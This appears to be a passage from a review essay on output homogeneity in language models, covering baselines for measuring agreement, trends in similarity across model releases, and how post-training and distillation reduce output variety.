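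Readers and models both favour certain positions in a document, so some overlap is inevitable. To estimate it, Nakayashiki and Watanabe replaced the chosen sentences at random with others of similar length from similar positions, and calculated how much overlap would remain. They subtracted this from the actual overlap. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model chooses 14. Two readers share about 4.1 of these, of which position and length account for 3.5. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7, of which position and length account for 5.9.

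| Pair | Excess overlap, as a share of the sentences chosen |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 asked again | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 20.3% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o asked again | 10.1% |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | 9.3% |
| Median pair of small models | 4.1% |
| Two readers | 4.0% |
| Median pair of older, simpler algorithms | −0.2% |

The typical pair of models agrees more than twice as much as two readers do, and GPT-5.4 and Claude agree five times as much. The near-zero result for simpler algorithms shows that the method doesn't find excess agreement between just any two automatic procedures. The median was 16.4% for two leading models and 4.1% for two small ones. This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that agreement rises with capability, even though this task has no correct answers. However, several of the small models sometimes listed the sentences in their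 original order, which would have lowered their agreement.

The paper's title overstates its results. The best model had an excess overlap of 4.7% with readers, so it predicted a reader's highlights about as well as another reader did, and no model clearly did better. Leading models partly agree with people about what matters, but they also agree with each other on many sentences that readers didn't choose.

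The size of the gap depends on how the sentences were selected. Each model contributed its top choices, while each reader contributed a random selection of highlights. When the researchers also selected the models' sentences partly at random, the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude fell from 20.3%, about five times the figure for readers, to 12.2%, about three times.

A more serious problem is that the models all had the same task, while one reader may have been looking for a quotation and another for a recipe. To test how much the task matters, the researchers took a model that had ranked sentences by importance and asked it to predict what a reader would highlight. It agreed with its original choices 39% as much as it usually agrees with itself, compared with 91% when the request was merely reworded. Sharing a task therefore matters a great deal, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap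 between models and readers. Even with two different tasks, the model's choices had an excess overlap of about 10%, more than twice the figure for two readers.

### Claims from chatbots and from the web

People also use chatbots to look things up, so the natural comparison is with a web search. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, since revised), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared the two on 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They asked 27 models about each topic in 200 ways and used a language model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims.

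They then grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two claims together if a smaller language model trained to recognise logical implication judged that each implied the other. They measured variety with the formula behind Schaeffer and colleagues' effective number of ideas, so a score of 1,000 means as much variety as 1,000 equally common claims. A source with many rare claims needs a larger sample to reveal them, so the researchers also adjusted the samples to cover a similar share of each source's claims.

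For comparison, they took up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. The search results had an average score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results covered a smaller share of the claims available on the web than the models' samples covered of the claims the models could produce.

*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, describes the range of knowledge from chatbots as "much narrower" than from a basic web search. This description fits the typical model better than the best one. The average score for variety was about 940 when models relied on their training alone, and about 1,600 when the researchers also gave them passages from web pages. Small models were more varied than large ones, but the score counts false claims as well as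 true ones.

The study shows that someone who replaces web searches with one chatbot will probably see a narrower range of claims, even after asking in many different ways. It doesn't show that a model is narrower than an individual writer, because it compares one model with many human authors, and forty web pages by different people should contain more variety than forty by the same person. It also doesn't show that different models make the same claims, because the scores measure variety within each model. Two chatbots could each cover a narrow but different range.

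A model's training data can provide another baseline. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares the variety of a model's output with that of the data available for training it. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of a book that real reviewers disagreed about. This comparison can show that the output is less varied than the data, but not whether that is bad. Wu and colleagues point out that models also produce efficient code more often than it appears in the data, a narrowing most users would welcome.

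### Which baseline answers which question

These baselines can give different verdicts on the same models because they answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Independent models of the same accuracy | Do models agree more than their accuracy alone would predict? |
| The same, with question difficulty included | Do they still agree more once some questions are harder for all of them? |
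| People given the same task | Would asking several people produce more variety than asking several models? |
| People acting for their own reasons | Are models' choices more uniform than people's everyday choices? |
| A web search | Does someone who relies on one chatbot see a narrower range of claims? |
| The training data | Has a model lost variety that its sources contained? |

The third row is the most relevant to the worry behind *Artificial Hivemind*. Someone who wants slogan ideas could ask several colleagues instead of several chatbots, and the colleagues would all get the same request. Nakayashiki and Watanabe see shared instructions as a flaw, but in this case they are part of the situation. Uninstructed readers are a better baseline for a different worry, that people will let models decide what is worth noticing in a text.

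### Why human answers are now hard to collect

The human baseline is the most relevant one, but it has become one of the hardest to obtain because paid online participants can easily ask a chatbot for their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that participants did this in a pilot they abandoned.

Existing records avoid some of this problem. Nakayashiki and Watanabe used highlights that readers had made over roughly seven years, so some predate ChatGPT. But researchers who rely on such records can't choose the task, and in this study only 19.4% of reader-document pairs had enough highlights to use. The records were also anonymous, so the two researchers couldn't tell whether a few enthusiastic readers had made many of the highlights.

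Web pages are becoming a less reliable human baseline too. Wright and colleagues ran their searches in January 2026, when some of the pages may already have contained text written by language models. They warn that if such text comes to dominate the web, search results could stop being more varied than chatbot answers. Chatbots would then compare well with search only because search results had become less varied.

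Supervised, in-person tests would stop people from using chatbots to answer. But if regular users have picked up ideas and phrases a chatbot often uses, even their unaided answers will resemble its output. Answers from before chatbots were common don't have this problem, but models may have seen them in training, and they exist only for questions that someone asked at the time.

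## Whether models are growing more alike, and what training contributes

Researchers can measure whether models are growing more alike without collecting answers from people. If the same prompts and metric give higher similarity scores for models from 2026 than for models from 2023, the models' answers have become more alike in some respect, even though a single score, such as a cosine similarity of 0.7, may mean little by itself. Two studies published in 2026 made this kind of comparison and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

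### Falling distances over three years

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. About half were closed models, whose weights the public can't download. Each model gave one answer to each of the 100 open-ended prompts used in *Artificial Hivemind*, and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects.

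The researchers sorted the releases into nine consecutive periods. Within each period, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between answers to the same prompt from different developers' models. They then fitted a straight line:

average distance = α + β × period

Here α is a constant and β is the average change in distance from one period to the next.

| Prompts | First period | Last period | Change per period (β) |
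|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.01385 |
| Open-ended requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.00167 |

Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, the fitted distance falls by about 0.11 on the creativity test, roughly a fifth of its starting value, and by about 0.013, or 4%, on ordinary requests. A user would be unlikely to notice the change on ordinary requests.

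To keep developers with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each period. The slope was negative every time on both sets of prompts, so its direction doesn't depend on which model represents a developer. It could still depend on which developers were active, because the early periods contain few models and new companies kept entering the market.

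The form of the answers might also explain the large drop on the creativity test. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and didn't control for length. If models now write lists of similar length and layout, the distance could fall even if the uses are as varied as before.

### Fifteen open models on 25 metrics

Qiu and colleagues compared fewer models in more detail. They studied fifteen open models, one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and IBM's Granite). Each model answered every prompt many times, so the researchers could track how much each model repeated itself separately from how much the models differed from one another.

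Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 metrics and fell on 17 of those, so newer models repeat themselves more in most respects. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 metrics, but rose on 14 of those.

| Metric | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | −10.0% |
| Sentence-level matching | +9.6% |
| BLEU (shared wording) | +1.2% |
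| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Response length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

The researchers conclude that models have become more like themselves but not more like one another. But the count of 14 out of 21 is a poor summary because it gives a closing phrase such as "I hope this helps" the same weight as the whole answer's meaning. In the researchers' own human study, stock openings had almost no bearing on how similar people found two responses.

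The largest percentages are also sensitive to changes in a single model, because five models a year give only ten pairs to compare. If none of the five ever ends an answer with an offer of further help, no pair differs on that feature. If one developer then trains its model to end every answer that way, that model differs from the other four, and the average distance rises from 0 to 4/10. The study computed its confidence intervals by resampling the prompts, not the models, so they don't show whether five other model families would have followed the same trend.

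### How much the metric explains

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that models moved closer together on embeddings of answers to open-ended requests, by about 4% over three years in one and 10% over two years in the other. The disagreement comes mainly from metrics that only Qiu and colleagues used. Their choice of models may also matter, since all were fairly small and open, but testing this would require sentence-level matching on the larger collection.

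The conflict is hardest to dismiss for meaning, where embeddings show convergence and sentence-level matching shows divergence. Sentence-level matching is arguably more trustworthy because it agreed better with people's judgements of meaning. However, its score also drops when one answer has sentences that match nothing in the other, and the gap in length between models grew by 31.5%. For example, two models could recommend the same holiday destination, but one could add four paragraphs about packing. Some of the 9.6% may therefore reflect length rather than disagreement.

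The embedding result has an alternative explanation too, which is that each model has become more repetitive. If every embedding has length 1, the average similarity between answers from models A and B depends only on the models' average embeddings, m_A and m_B:

average similarity = m_A · m_B = ‖m_A‖ × ‖m_B‖ × cos θ

The angle θ measures how much the two averages differ in direction. The length ‖m_A‖ measures how consistent model A's answers are, because its square equals the average similarity between two independent answers from A.

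Suppose that each model's answers have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, and that cos θ is 0.9. The similarity between the models is then 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72. If both models become more repetitive, so that the average similarity within each rises to 0.90, the similarity between them rises to 0.81 and the distance falls from 0.28 to 0.19, even though θ, the angle between their average answers, hasn't changed.

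Patel and colleagues collected one answer per model and prompt, so they can't tell whether each model's own answers became less varied or the models adopted each other's ideas. Someone who asks two chatbots once each gets more similar answers either way, but the first problem would call for more variety within each model and the second for more difference between models.

### One-word answers

One-word answers avoid most of these problems, since two words either match or don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to give one-word answers to 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Of the trees the models named, 95% were oaks. In a survey of American students from around 2004, 31% named oak first.

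Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂(share of other models' answers that are the same)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' replies match it, and 3 bits if an eighth do. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. A model with a low average score conforms closely to the others.

Among 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to conform more, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal. But this sometimes compares a developer's large older model with a small newer one. When Parikh compared large models with large ones and small with small, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

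That average combines different trends across developers. GPT's score fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen also became more conformist. Claude fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest score of any model, then rose to 1.76 for Claude Fable 5 and 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Recent Claude models still vary, with Opus 5.5 scoring 1.35.

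Part of the trend toward conformity may come from newer models reasoning before they answer, rather than from narrower learned preferences. Many recent models reason first, and users can turn this off in 25 of those in the census. These 25 models averaged 1.54 bits with their usual settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off.

The test also measures only a model's choice of one word, so it provides no evidence about longer answers. The trend may even be the opposite on factual topics, since Wright and colleagues found that newer models tend to make more varied claims.

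### Grammar and style

The grammar of writing can also become more uniform. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news paragraphs by two generations of models with opening paragraphs from the *New York Times*. The older models were base models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families, released before October 2023. The newer ones were assistants, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model received a real headline and the first three words of the article.

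The researchers analysed every sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules written by linguists. The grammar identifies the constructions in a sentence and assigns each word a grammatical type, such as a verb that takes an object. The researchers then measured the variety of constructions and word types with Shannon entropy, which also underlies Schaeffer and colleagues' effective number of ideas.

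The newspaper's own writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions than the older ones, and their variety of word types fell even more. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up only 1% to 4% of the newer models' text, compared with 35% to 39% of the older models' text and 32% of the newspaper's in 2025.

This isn't good evidence of a trend over time, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were assistants. The prompts also differed. The base models continued the text, while the assistants were told to write as professional journalists and produce one paragraph of two or three sentences, which could encourage long sentences. The experiment also measures variety within each model's texts, not how alike different models are.

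Models can all change in the same way without becoming more alike, because an equal shift leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that models from 2024 tended to use a formal style with many nouns, while models from 2026 write more direct and argumentative prose. GPT, Claude and Gemini all changed in this way, yet each kept its own recognisable style.

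### Training on another model's outputs

Experiments can show what causes models to become more alike, because researchers can change the training data and keep the rest the same. Trends can't show this because developers change many things between releases.

In one of two such experiments, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

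The other experiment used a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B. Two copies were fine-tuned on answers to the same prompts, one on answers by Llama's assistant and the other on answers by Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, so the fingerprint depended mostly on the fine-tuning data rather than the base model.

Together, the results show that training on other models' outputs tends to make assistants similar when developers use the same teacher model, and can make them distinct when the teachers differ. The experiments don't show how much of this similarity or difference is in the assistants' ideas, because the classifier could use any feature of the text. They also involved only small models and a single stage of fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model goes through several stages with data from many sources.

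Imitation can extend beyond prose. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carrying out tasks with software tools, then compared the tuned model's behaviour with Claude's. It also compared the model with DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, as a control, because training on any competent example might make a model behave more like competent models in general. On one of the paper's measures, the tuned model's behaviour shifted towards Claude's.

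### Where variety is lost after pre-training

Because the OLMo checkpoints are published, researchers can see when in training a model's answers become less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the "Think", "Instruct" and "RL-Zero" lines of OLMo 3 7B. They took 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to short stories, and measured the average embedding distance between a model's own answers.

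The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines go through the same three kinds of training, so the method alone can't explain why they lose variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two teacher models, while the Instruct line's data came from more sources. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint and regained a median of 40% of the variety the checkpoint had lost.

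However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and in whether the examples include written reasoning, and retraining a model that has already narrowed may have its own effects. A direct test would train the same base model on the same prompts, using responses from two teachers in one run and ten in another.

The reasoning format was easier to rule out as the cause of the lost variety. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy on hard tasks fell but variety didn't recover.

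Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all their variety but were no better than the base model's.

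Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 Instruct with Tülu 3, an assistant built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, at matching stages of training. The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation, and to 0.164 after further reinforcement learning. The models also moved closer on sentence-level matching and on two measures of shared wording.

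Over the same training stages, the two models' styles diverged, and by the end they differed more often in whether they used headers, stock openings and stock closings. Preference optimisation can make two models' answers more alike in substance while strengthening habits that a classifier can use to tell them apart, which may be how the puzzle at the centre of the debate arises.

This evidence comes from only one pair of models. The Allen Institute for AI made both, so similar preference data could explain why they converged. Some of the convergence may also come from increased repetition in the models' outputs, by the arithmetic given earlier. The OLMo checkpoints are from the Instruct line, which lost 23% of its original variety during preference optimisation.

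Parikh also tested checkpoints from these pipelines, but measured how closely each stage's one-word answers matched those of the 105 models in the census. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, surprisal fell from 5.88 bits for the base model to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.15 after the remaining stages. This is consistent with the results for longer answers, because Qiu and colleagues measure change from supervised fine-tuning onwards and use the base models only as a reference. Part of the first drop comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all.

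Later training doesn't always increase conformity. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3's one-word answers became slightly less like other models' (surprisal rose from 5.62 to 5.92 bits), while its longer answers became more like OLMo's.

### Whether base models already share the same favourites

Fine-tuning might create a preference for the river metaphor or bring out one that the base model already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues for the second explanation.

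Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The resulting model still had a clear favourite comparison for every topic except hope, and it can't have copied those favourites from the metaphors in its fine-tuning data.

They then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model never adopted comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich.

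Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up contradicts the strong form of this claim, because the model did learn the unlikely metaphor for time when five to seven of about a thousand training examples were copies of it. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that fine-tuning strengthens an existing preference much more easily than it creates a new one.

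In a direct test, base models gave varied answers to a plain request to complete a metaphor. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, they kept giving the same few answers, even without any fine-tuning.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
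| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

Each of the three base models clearly repeats itself, but their outputs only partly match. The most common comparison for doubt is the same in all three, as is the one for language. For time, Llama's most common comparison differs from the other two models', although all three were trained on similar web text.

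A base model's preference may come from chatbot text rather than human writing. The web now contains many chatbot conversations, and a phrase like "Happy to help" may lead the model to imitate them. If so, some of the convergence that appears to come from pre-training would be indirect distillation. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the pre-training data, so they can't rule this out.

The evidence doesn't fit the simplest version of the shared-data explanation, which is that models repeat the most common word. Of the 96 categories in Parikh's census, only 14 had a most popular answer that was also the most common word among the answers given. If models had chosen among those answers in proportion to how common the words are in ordinary text, the most popular answer would have had an average share of 12% rather than 63%.

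Fine-tuning can introduce a shared answer that the base model rarely gives. Asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model never chose it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%, and later training stages reduced its share to 2%. But for most ordinary categories, such as trees, the base model already ranked the census favourite above the other popular answers, so that preference came from pre-training.

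### What outsiders can't see in closed models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, GPT or Gemini because the developers don't release the base models, the checkpoints between training stages or the training data. They can measure how similar the finished models' answers are, but any explanation of that similarity relies on an analogy with much smaller open models.

The most important unknown is how much the companies' training data overlap. Two closed models might agree because both learned from the same web pages, because both companies' raters liked the same kinds of answer, or because one model was trained on the other's outputs. Patel and colleagues excluded pairs of models from the same developer to reduce the effect of shared training, but they acknowledge that they couldn't account for undisclosed distillation between companies. This is a serious gap now that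 some Kimi and Qwen models pass for Claude or GPT. A few models trained heavily on others' outputs could lower the average distance between models without Claude and GPT becoming more alike.

DeepSeek's models partly show what later training can do at a larger scale, because the company publishes more about how it makes them. According to its documentation, DeepSeek V3.2 was made from the earlier V3 models through continued training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, without a separate pre-training run. In the census, V3.2 was one of the least conformist models, with a surprisal of 3.23 bits, double the 1.61 bits of the older V3-0324.

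When Parikh took both models' most probable answers instead of sampling, the gap narrowed, with scores of 1.48 and 2.03 bits, so the newer recipe mainly made the model sample more widely. The same company's next models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 1.89 and 1.81. A developer's choices after pre-training can therefore remove much of a model's conformity, and the next release can restore much of it.
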